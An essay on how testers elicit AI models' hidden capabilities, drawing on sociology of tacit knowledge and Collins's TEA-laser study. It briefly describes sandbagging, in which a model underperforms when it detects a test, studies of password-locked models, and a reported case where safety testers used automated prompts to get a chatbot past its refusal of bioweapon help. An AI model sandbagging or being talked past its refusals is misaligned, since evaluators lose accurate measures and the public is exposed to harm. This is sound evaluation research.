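# Tacit knowledge and the skill of eliciting AI capabilities

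## Capability elicitation and who can do it well

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, by wording the request well, giving the model tools, letting it try many times or training it further. Testers need it because a model's ordinary answers often understate what it can do, and anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the most that a determined person could get out of it. Model developers do this testing themselves, as do government institutes, non-profit organisations and independent firms.

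It is still unsettled how much of the skill an outsider can learn from manuals and software, and how much requires time alongside people who already have it. Sociologists of science have long studied skills that people pass on in person but not through documents, among laser builders and in nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Their work offers a way to think about who can test AI models well.

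### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task it can complete only if it has an ability that might help someone do serious harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security. Testers give the model code with a flaw, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw to reach a hidden piece of information and submits that information. Before building such a task, testers should settle which decision the result will inform, who might misuse the model and how, which abilities would be decisive for that person, and what level of ability counts as dangerous.

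Even this simple design can give misleading results. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized solution. If it has internet access, it may find one online. Removing that access prevents the second problem but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet.

If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. If a test misses the ability, the developer has no apparent reason to take that precaution. Gekker and colleagues also point to the opposite error, in which an over-strict test leads to needless restrictions, and people may stop trusting the tests by the time a real danger turns up.

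A model's score depends partly on the tester because a model can have an ability without showing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions, and "possesses" the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the ability. In a translation test, for example, it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

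A tester measures a model's ability by searching over elicitation methods. The model's ability on a task is roughly the highest score it can reach with any reasonable method, whereas the tester reports the highest score among the methods she tried. Her figure can match the model's ability or fall short of it, and a shortfall caused by her choice of methods is called under-elicitation. A high score from a sound test is therefore good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a slightly different prompt might have raised the score.

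The score can also come out too high if a tester keeps adjusting her prompts on the same questions she uses for the reported score, because the prompts end up fitted to those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "elicitation" a little more broadly than is usual in safety work, to include measuring typical performance as well as the maximum, though the maximum is what matters when the worry is a missed danger.

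A score reported on its own is hard to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that without an account of the elicitation, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Ways of drawing out an ability

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the fewest resources. It means choosing the words, examples and format of the request. For example, a user might tell the model to break a problem into steps or plan before acting.

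Repeated sampling means giving a model the same task many times and keeping the best answer, or counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The right number to report depends on the threat. The 64% figure applies to an attacker who can make 20 attempts and easily check each one, but someone who gets a single try has only a 5% chance.

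A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions, so that it can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes the model itself. Fine-tuning matters most in testing when misusers could also fine-tune the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that if a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers need to be able to fine-tune it, because anyone who downloads it will be able to.

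*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. On that estimate, two tests of the same model that both look competent could produce results as far apart as those of two models trained with very different amounts of compute.

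Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways it could arise. A developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a capable model with its own aims might behave harmlessly because it detects the test. Poor prompts can produce the same low score, so a tester can't tell from the score alone what caused it.

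### The same model before and after

A refusal can also lower a model's score. In May 2026, the New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four experts at the AI Security Institute asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The chatbot declined, but it produced detailed instructions after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. This was a test of the chatbot's safeguards, which the International Network treats as a separate field. But a tester who marked the first refusal as a failure on a knowledge test would have wrongly recorded that the chatbot was unable to give the instructions.

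That example was not measured, and even measured cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand what the model can do. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding a model's known ability. They trained a coding model with seven billion parameters to write good programs only when the request contained a password. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model with one billion parameters, so ordinary testing would have shown only the weaker model's results. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on a few good solutions, without using the password, and recovered most of the missing coding ability. On tasks with long written answers, one worked example was often enough.

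The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model to program, because it used only a handful of examples and the researchers knew the model already had the ability, having hidden it themselves. A stronger objection is that the hiding was artificial and the models were small even for 2024. Abilities that are hidden naturally might be harder or easier to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that only a few natural failures of this kind were known, not counting gains from tools and scaffolds. *The Elicitation Game*, a later paper with a similar method, refers to "numerous cases" in which hidden abilities were discovered, sometimes long after a model's release.

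In the 2024 experiment, when the researchers trained the locked model on answers that were often wrong, its performance stayed lower however many answers they used. A tester who can neither produce nor recognise good work in a field is therefore at a disadvantage that a larger computing budget may not fix.

### Where testers learn the skill

Suppose, then, that some people are better at this than others. Where did they get good at it?

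One answer is that people who are good at elicitation learned it while working for developers, so outside testers need to hire former developer staff. This strong claim is easier to find in hiring decisions than in published arguments, but several people have made milder ones. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage hopes that his new auditing institute will benefit from his "practical experiences" at OpenAI, though he gives as much weight to what he has learned by following the industry. Thurnherr and colleagues write that much of the expertise and data needed to develop tests is in the private sector. Shayne Longpre argues for outside testing in his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, but he credits developers' own teams with "a lot of expertise and deeper access".

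The hiring record is consistent with this. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, according to TIME's 2024 article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), once led a model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute also employs OpenAI and Google alumni.

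This record is limited evidence, because people who leave developers bring general machine-learning ability and useful contacts along with whatever they know about elicitation, and an employer could want them for any of these. Barnes's case even suggests that people can develop elicitation skill outside AI developers. She decided to leave in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so she and her colleagues must have worked out much of their present method at METR. TIME's reporter judged in 2024 that few people had thought as much about how to elicit danger from AI systems as this group, most of whom looked like students.

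The International Network's guidance reflects a different view, that outsiders can learn the work from documents, software and practice. The Network published it in July 2026 for "current and prospective third-party evaluators". It explains which settings to vary and which records to keep, and recommends standalone test software such as Inspect and Moonshot. It does not require evaluators to have spent time at a developer. However, it covers only automated tests that already exist, and refers readers elsewhere for designing scaffolds and testing agents. Agents act over many steps, and testing them probably leaves the most room for a tester's judgement.

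The AI Security Institute takes a position in between. It has published a checklist, but it calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. For the more intuitive and creative parts, it relies on evolving norms within what it calls a community of practice. This suggests that some of the skill comes from working with other testers, though the Institute does not say they have to work at a developer.

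Others think the main problem is testers' working conditions rather than their skill. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers miss dangerous abilities because developers give them too little access, information and time. They distinguish "black-box" access, where testers can only send requests and read outputs, from "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings and "white-box" access, which covers all of them and lets testers fine-tune the model. Even a gifted tester could not have run Greenblatt's experiment with black-box access. Testers also need time to rerun and debug a test that has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.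 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise bases its plan for private auditors on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Money also limits outsiders, partly because repeated attempts use computing time and partly because of pay. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the experts needed for testing can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". His remark is about where these experts work and would be just as true if they had learned everything at university, so it doesn't support the inside-training view, as is sometimes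 assumed.

The skill of eliciting AI capabilities can be hard to write down without being concentrated among AI developers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that good evaluators are scarce because the job requires judgement that is hard to codify, deep knowledge of a professional field, and familiarity with how AI systems fail. It holds that ten thousand weaker evaluators do not replace a hundred excellent ones. But these scarce evaluators are specialists in their fields, and most virologists, for example, have never worked for an AI company. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes that developers may lack the necessary expertise in highly specialised or classified areas.

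Recent arrangements make it still harder to separate the effect of access from that of inside training. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices and roughly the access of its own risk-evaluation staff, and encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised, but they include discussions with its researchers and engineers. If these teams find abilities that earlier outside testers missed, the reason could be the model checkpoints or the conversations with staff, and a fair comparison would have to vary the two separately.

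### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people have put into words, symbols or code, so that others can copy it without meeting its author. Prompt templates and scaffold source code are explicit. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into such a form, and perhaps nobody can; the sociologist Harry Collins divides it into kinds according to why it stays unspoken. A tester's sense that a model failed because it misread the instructions, and that another day's work on the prompt would improve the result, may be tacit. But this applies the theory to a new case, and the tester might be following a rule that she could write down if asked.

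If the important part of elicitation can be written down, governments can build up good testing by publishing guidance and sharing tools. If it is tacit, it will spread mainly through people, so it will matter where they have worked and with whom. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who serve several developers could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge of one company's systems to another. If so, some skill in elicitation can presumably spread the same way.

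A tester hired from a developer may bring ties to the company along with the skill, which could compromise the tester's independence. Financial ties can be cut, though sometimes at a loss. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he described to The New York Times as "expensive". Past employment is harder to leave behind. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days into the job, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, so it is poor evidence that Burns would have been biased, but it does show that a testing body can lose someone with inside experience because of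 where he gained it. Staying outside the developers doesn't guarantee independence either, because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, a testing firm that depends on them for repeat business has its own reason to produce favourable results.

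## What tacit knowledge is

The phrase "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher and developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Sociologists and economists have since used it in ways he didn't intend, and they disagree mainly about why some knowledge stays unwritten. This matters in practice because a skill that nobody has bothered to write down needs a different remedy from one that nobody can write down.

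### Polanyi on attending from and attending to

Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan is ambiguous. It could mean that we can't tell everything we know at once, or that there are parts of it nobody could ever tell.

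Polanyi explains tacit knowledge by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone hammering in a nail watches the nail. She also feels the handle against her palm, but she uses that feeling only to judge how the blow has landed. Polanyi calls the nail the focal object and the feelings in her palm subsidiary clues, and says that she attends from the clues to the nail. Reading works the same way, as the philosopher Charles Lowney explains in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). A reader attends from letters to a word, from words to a sentence, and from sentences to a story.

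This accounts for some of the trouble people have in describing their skills. If the carpenter turns her attention to the feelings in her palm, they stop guiding the hammer. A pianist who starts thinking about his fingers may have to stop playing. When either of them describes the clues, they describe them as they appear under inspection, not as they were while guiding the hand. Lowney adds that there are a great many clues, and each looks irrelevant on its own, so any list will leave some out.

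A skill that relies on tacit knowledge can still be taught. On Lowney's reading, Polanyi thought that people could put much of their tacit knowledge into words, and that it could then become tacit again. For example, a driver who learned to check her mirror from an instruction does it years later without thinking.

Polanyi also gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over must steer into a curve on the side towards which she is falling, and the radius of that curve should obey

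r ∝ v² / α

where r is the radius, v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. At half the speed, then, she needs a curve with a quarter of the radius to correct the same lean. Nobody rides by working this out, and a learner who memorised the formula would still fall off. Harry Collins draws a different moral in a passage that Thornton quotes: a robot with faster reactions might ride by the formula, so this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The two men are asking different questions here. Polanyi wants to know what the rider relies on, whereas Collins wants to know whether anyone has a description good enough for something else to do the task.

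Polanyi also made a much larger claim, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Applying a written rule takes skill that the rule doesn't supply. He held, for instance, that any rules for drawing conclusions from evidence must be highly ambiguous, and Lowney takes him to mean that people reduce the ambiguity by taking part in the practice. But the larger claim covers even the most thoroughly written-down knowledge, such as textbook physics, so on its own it isn't enough to determine which skills can be conveyed in writing.

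### Ryle's regress, and what it proves

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued against the view that a person acts intelligently by first consulting a rule and then following it.

At least some intelligent action must happen without first consulting a rule. A person can consult rules well or badly, since she can pick the wrong rule or apply the right one at the wrong moment. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another rule, about choosing rules, and so on without end. She would never get round to acting, yet people plainly do act intelligently.

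I don't think it follows from this argument that nobody can write such skills down, and neither do its critics. In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply that a person can use factual knowledge without first reciting it to herself. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob is using her knowledge that knobs open doors. If they are right, knowing how might be entirely factual, and at least partly possible to put into words.

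The regress is also too general to distinguish one skill from another. Even instructions for boiling an egg rely on the reader's ability to recognise boiling water, yet a cookery book can still teach someone to boil an egg. The argument shows that every text relies on abilities its reader already has. To find out how much a particular text requires of a particular reader, we have to give it to her and see whether she can follow it.

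Collins relies on a version of the regress from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which he states as "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, 12, 14. But the instruction to keep adding 2 doesn't rule out 82, 822, 8222, which adds the digit 2 to the end of each number. Since everyone still knows how to go on, Collins concludes that something besides the wording leads us to continue the same way. He first called this a shared form of life, and later tacit knowledge.

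Thornton thinks this is wrong. A doubt can be possible in some circumstances without anybody having it, and Wittgenstein wrote that he gave the other person every explanation he could give himself. On this reading, the teacher has no further knowledge of the rule that she fails to pass on. The pupil who continues "10, 12, 14" has understood the explanation, which was complete for a pupil like her. Thornton's argument seems stronger to me, but Collins's practical point still holds, because many real pupils are not like her.

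### Collins's three kinds

Collins published his first paper in 1974, on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, and he changed the paper's subtitle as a result. He explains in the Polanyi Society exchange that he has always been interested in how knowledge spreads between groups, and he leaves the study of individual insight to others.

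Harry Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) begins with explicit knowledge, which he thought other writers had neglected. He defines it as knowledge that people can pass on, at least to some extent, by using "strings" in the right circumstances. A string is any physical thing with a pattern on it, such as ink on paper or sound waves in air, and it has no meaning until someone interprets it. People can make knowledge explicit by saying more (a longer string), by converting it into another form (as in decoding a cipher), by building a machine that does the job, or by explaining the process scientifically.

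He then sorts tacit knowledge by how strongly it resists all this.

Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest kind to make explicit. It is tacit, he says, "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that the learner lacks it. The expert can explain it if asked the right question. Any particular piece of this knowledge can be put into words, though there is always more to uncover.

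Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned by. Collins attributes this to the way people work rather than to the task of typing, because a machine could scan a page and retype it without this problem. Scientists can therefore explain somatic knowledge in principle, and engineers can mechanise it, even if the explanation doesn't help the typist.

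Collective tacit knowledge is the kind he thinks nobody can make explicit, at least as far as anyone can foresee. It consists of judgements that depend on social context and change as the society changes. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book in the same Polanyi Society issue, gives the example of a flow chart for diagnosing a rash. The chart assumes that the patient found the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, a threshold that varies between cultures. It also assumes that the doctor can tell a rash from a burn and so picks the right chart.

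Most activities involve more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Driving takes bodily control of the car and a sense of how other drivers in that country behave, so driving in China takes different knowledge from driving elsewhere. Collins analyses a master baker similarly. Machines can take over much of the baker's work with the dough, but people who eat bread still have to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and remain acceptable.

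### The 2001 list, and how each kind passes on

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), published nine years before the book, studies physicists trying to repeat a difficult Russian measurement on sapphire. It makes personal contact part of the definition of tacit knowledge and gives a finer list than the book does, with five kinds that a visit to another laboratory can pass on.

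| Kind in the 2001 list | Why the learner lacks it | What passes it on | Nearest kind in the 2010 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert guards a trick of the trade, or the journal has no room for it | Disclosure, or a visit that reveals it | Relational |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner focus on different variables, so one doesn't think to tell and the other doesn't know what to ask | Watching each other work, and the dialogue that follows | Relational |
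| Ostensive | Words, diagrams and photographs can't convey it | Pointing, demonstrating, letting the learner feel it | Relational |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it is important | Copying the expert's habits, or comparing practices until the important habit shows up | Relational |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language grammatically | Apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, usually through long membership of a group | Somatic or collective |

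The last column is approximate, because Collins later said that all his earlier writing had confused the three kinds. He explains, plausibly, that they feel alike to anyone who has them or lacks them, that they usually occur together, and that in each case the learner seems to need time with someone who already knows. So we can't tell from a successful visit which kind the visitor had lacked. She may have picked up a habit that neither party noticed, or learned a fact that could have been emailed.

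Unrecognised knowledge is unusual because neither party knows it has passed between them. It can become explicit later, when the science improves and someone works out why the habit mattered. A stranger can also help make it explicit. Collins compares the situation with anthropology, in which a visitor notices what local people take for granted and can't describe.

Philosophers disagree about uncognised knowledge, such as our ability to form sentences. Reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to explain this ability one day, which would make it unrecognised knowledge that has only taken longer to recognise. Others hold that language is irreducibly social. Collins (2001) leaves the question open because, whichever side is right, experimenters who meet a new and half-understood technique will have to learn parts of it tacitly.

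He describes four ways that esoteric skills become routine. People can talk to and watch one another until what was not obvious becomes obvious. Science can turn unrecognised knowledge into something people can state. Contact between laboratories can spread an ability through a whole field while still no one can explain it. Finally, someone can package the procedure in a device that works at the turn of a key, so that users get the result without acquiring the skill. Sociologists call this last route black-boxing, which is unrelated to "black-box" access to an AI model.

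### Perhaps it just costs too much to write

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argue in "The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness" (2000) that much of what people call tacit is knowledge that nobody has found worth paying to write down. Writing and updating a text costs money, and a new field may need a new vocabulary before anyone can write usefully about it. The benefit depends on how many people will use the text and for how long. When the cost exceeds the benefit, the knowledge stays in people's heads, and an observer may wrongly conclude that it can't be put into words.

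"The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness" (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) also describes the displaced codebook. Members of a group may have learned their work from manuals and papers so thoroughly that nobody opens or mentions them any more. An outsider sees people working without instructions and concludes that their knowledge is tacit. But the instructions exist, and she could read them if someone told her which documents they were.

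Collins and the economists agree on much of this. The economists' unprofitable manual and Collins's overcrowded journal are nearly the same example, and his relational category could include most of their examples. Collins even proposes an easy form of codification, in which experimenters report how many attempts a result took them at first and how many it takes them now, so that others know how long to persevere. They disagree about what would remain tacit if writing knowledge down took no time or money. Collins thinks collective knowledge would, while the economists would expect little of practical importance to remain.

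Their position can explain too much. If a manual fails to teach a skill, one can always say that a longer manual would have worked and that nobody paid for one. To be testable, the cost explanation has to predict that when somebody does pay for the longer manual, newcomers who read it can do the work. Some manuals have succeeded in this way and others have failed.

In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, Michael Lynch (2013) considers who benefits from calling knowledge tacit. He focuses on relational tacit knowledge, which Collins finds theoretically dull, because it shows how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit is and how people can exploit that ambiguity. Experts who say their skill can't be described may be right, but they are also protecting their position, just as a manager who insists that everything is in the manual may be thinking of replacing them. A tester's claim that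 her skill can't be described is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Objections to Collins's scheme, and his replies

Thornton raises a problem for any account of tacit knowledge, which must show that its subject is both tacit and knowledge. He takes one of Collins's own cases, in which laser builders successfully copied a good design, including a short electrical lead, without knowing that the lead's length mattered. Their ignorance makes the matter tacit, but it is hard to say who *knew* anything about the lead.

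Thornton has a similar complaint about the typist. If a machine's success at typing makes human typing less tacit, the status of a typist's knowledge depends on what engineers have built elsewhere, whether or not she has heard of it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins has changed the subject from how people know a task to what the task is like. I think the charge is fair, but it matters less than he suggests to anyone interested in transfer, because someone who wants to hand on a task may not care whether she does it by teaching a person or building a device.

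In the Polanyi Society exchange, Collins replies to puzzles of this sort that if he can ride a bicycle, he knows how to ride a bicycle, whether or not he knows how he does it. On his view, a piece of knowledge can be tacit one day and explicit the next, and while it is tacit it passes between people as tacit knowledge does. He admits that there is "something not quite squared-away" in treating knowledge as a kind of stuff that moves around while also saying that only humans know things.

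Lowney objects that Collins misclassifies craft. When a martial artist meets an unfamiliar strike with a new and fitting response, or a jazz musician finds the right next chord, Lowney sees creativity and judgement that belong to the body and the practice. He thinks Collins reduces these to mechanism in order to keep everything distinctively human in the social category. Collins answers that Lowney misreads him by assigning whole activities to single kinds of tacit knowledge. He argues that a fighter who wins by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat has not made a right move, because what counts as one is a collective matter.

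That answer saves the scheme but makes it less useful. If every interesting activity contains all three kinds, we can't use them to predict how a given person will learn a given skill until somebody has broken the activity into its parts. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, a critical paper of 2015, questions both the definition and the name of the relational category. The scheme also seems to have a gap, since it has no obvious place for know-how that is intellectual and belongs to one person, such as a mathematician's private sense of which approach will work. That sense isn't bodily in any useful way, and her colleagues may not share it.

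Stephen Turner argues in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* that Collins confuses the collective with the social. In Turner's view, the evidence shows that people learn from one another through interaction, but not that the group itself holds a body of knowledge that individuals draw on. A social account would explain the same facts without assuming that collective knowledge exists. The dispute has practical consequences because, if Turner is right, a learner needs enough correction from enough people, and group membership is merely the usual way to get it.

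Trevor Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension in Collins's work as a whole between the realism behind tacit knowledge and the constructivism behind his other famous idea, the experimenter's regress. In the regress, scientists judge a result by the experimenter's competence and the competence by the result. An observer who says that one laboratory has tacit knowledge and another lacks it must assume that the first laboratory really succeeded, but where the regress operates, scientists are still disputing whether anybody succeeded.

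Collins had part of an answer to this before Pinch wrote. In the 2001 paper, he says he deliberately chose a low epistemological level so that working scientists would recognise their world in his account, and he defends switching levels for different purposes. He also confines the regress to disputed claims. When everyone agrees what a good result looks like, a result in the right range shows that the experimenter has the skill. This distinction seems reasonable as long as one can tell whether there is agreement or dispute. It is less help when nobody knows the right answer and nobody has started to argue about it yet.

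### A skill exercised through text and code

None of these writers was discussing how people test AI models, so what follows extends their theories to a new case. A tester writes prompts and code, reads the model's output and decides what to try next. Every visible step is typed and recorded in her files, which anyone with permission can copy.

Almost none of this skill is somatic in Collins's scheme, since the body does little beyond typing and reading. Much of the rest should be relational, and the files should convey a good share of it. Opening them reveals what was concealed. A person who copies a colleague's scaffold also copies features whose importance neither of them has noticed, much as the laser builders copied their short lead. Mismatched salience is harder to overcome, because a log of ten thousand choices doesn't mark the six that mattered and omits the options that the tester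 considered but never typed, so the reader needs somebody to ask.

Collective knowledge would remain in the standards testers apply. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a capability depends on what a "reasonable" prompt could bring out, and no file specifies what counts as reasonable. Collins would expect testers to learn this from other testers, though not necessarily by working beside them. He holds that collective knowledge lies largely in a community's language and less in its practices, so a person can acquire "interactional expertise" by talking at length with practitioners without doing their job. On this view, an outside tester who spent a year talking with a developer's staff might acquire most of their judgement.

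Polanyi gives less reason to trust written records. A log preserves what the tester typed, but not what she noticed in the model's answer that made her type it. Two people can read the same transcript, and only one of them may notice that the model has misunderstood the task. A list of warning signs would help, but a learner has to work through many transcripts before she notices the failure itself rather than the separate signs. Polanyi also thought that apprentices who watch a master pick up rules that the master doesn't know he follows, which favours working together over relying on documents, even when the work itself is reading text. Ryle's argument suggests that practice with correction matters more than reading, but it doesn't address where the practice should happen.

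The economists would first consider how quickly elicitation methods change. The AI Security Institute found that these methods transfer poorly from one model to another, and a manual that goes out of date with each release may never be worth the effort of writing. The skill would then look tacit for years only because nobody had written it down.

Language models complicate Collins's account. He argued in 2010 that machines lack collective tacit knowledge, but acknowledged that later developments could undermine his three-way division. According to Lowney, Collins's test for whether a machine had such knowledge was fluency, meaning that it could reply appropriately to whatever people said to it. Models trained mainly on text now converse fluently on most subjects. Either fluency was too weak a test, or writing carries more of a community's unspoken knowledge than Collins supposed. The second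 possibility would also weaken his reasons for thinking that outsiders must learn by taking part.

These theories predict different results when capable outsiders are given an expert team's complete logs and code. If the outsiders soon do as well as the experts, the missing knowledge was concealed or merely unpublished. If they catch up only once they can question the team, the problem was mismatched salience. If they need months of working with the team, that would favour Polanyi's account, or Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge. If they catch up once someone pays for a good manual, that would favour the economists. But months of shared work also include months of practice, so a fair comparison would have to give the outsiders with the manual just as long to practise.

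## Rebuilding a laser and repeating a measurement

Two of Collins's case studies come close to comparing learning from documents with learning through personal contact. In both, physicists read published accounts of what a distant laboratory could do, tried to do the same, and failed. Most of those who later succeeded had dealt directly with people who already had the skill. Writers on tacit knowledge often cite these studies, but secrecy and rivalry could explain some of what Collins saw.

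### The TEA laser in Britain

A gas laser can give more power if its gas is at higher pressure, but at high pressure the electric current that excites the gas tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly. Many laboratories worked on this problem in the late 1960s without getting the pressure much above half an atmosphere. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. It sent the current across the laser, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The laboratory had had a working version since early 1968, but it stayed classified for two years.

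The laser was not large, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Somebody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed British physicists who were building one for the first time. In the summer of 1971 he located seven laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, two in government and five in universities. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. Since this method can miss a group that the others haven't heard of, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for articles that cited the original papers. The questionnaire found three of the seven laboratories, the applications four, and the article search one, but he found no new laboratories this way. He later interviewed physicists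 at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned one with a working laser, or people had moved between the two. Collins diagrammed the twelve main links along which the knowledge travelled, four of which involved people moving long-term for fellowships, student placements or periods of work. A single visit often wasn't enough, and a group whose laser failed would telephone or visit again.

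The failures were partly due to the articles. In 1974, Collins thought that the early ones did little more than claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the journals had contained "very good information", but his 1974 judgement is probably more reliable because the interviews were recent. The deliberate omissions also make the failures weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, since we can't tell how much a complete article would have taught.

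A much fuller article appeared before Collins finished his paper, with scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. This was the closest the study came to testing the economists' view that a good enough manual will work, but the 1974 paper doesn't report the outcome.

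Collins was careful not to rule out building the laser from print. He pointed out that someone might even reinvent it without reading anything. A French laboratory and a British defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon had come close, and were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

### What the builders could not tell each other

The people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One developer told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked, so he could hardly have given a visitor a complete list of the features that mattered.

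The best-known example is the short electrical lead, which builders copied without knowing that its length mattered. It ran from a capacitor to the top electrode, and if it was too long, its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. A circuit diagram shows that two parts are connected but not how far apart they are. Collins explained to Physics Today that anyone working only from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode, while someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

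The experts passed on a false belief about the electrodes. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape, known as a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard could not. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that talking to the other British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The learner had completely explicit equations but did not know that they hardly mattered.

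Another British group, which started too late to join the sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy failed, and the group gave up without finding out why. The builders may have missed a difference they had no reason to look for. The original may also have been unreliable. Another physicist told Collins that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the machines worked perhaps one day in five, and an exact copy of such a laser would also have failed on most days.

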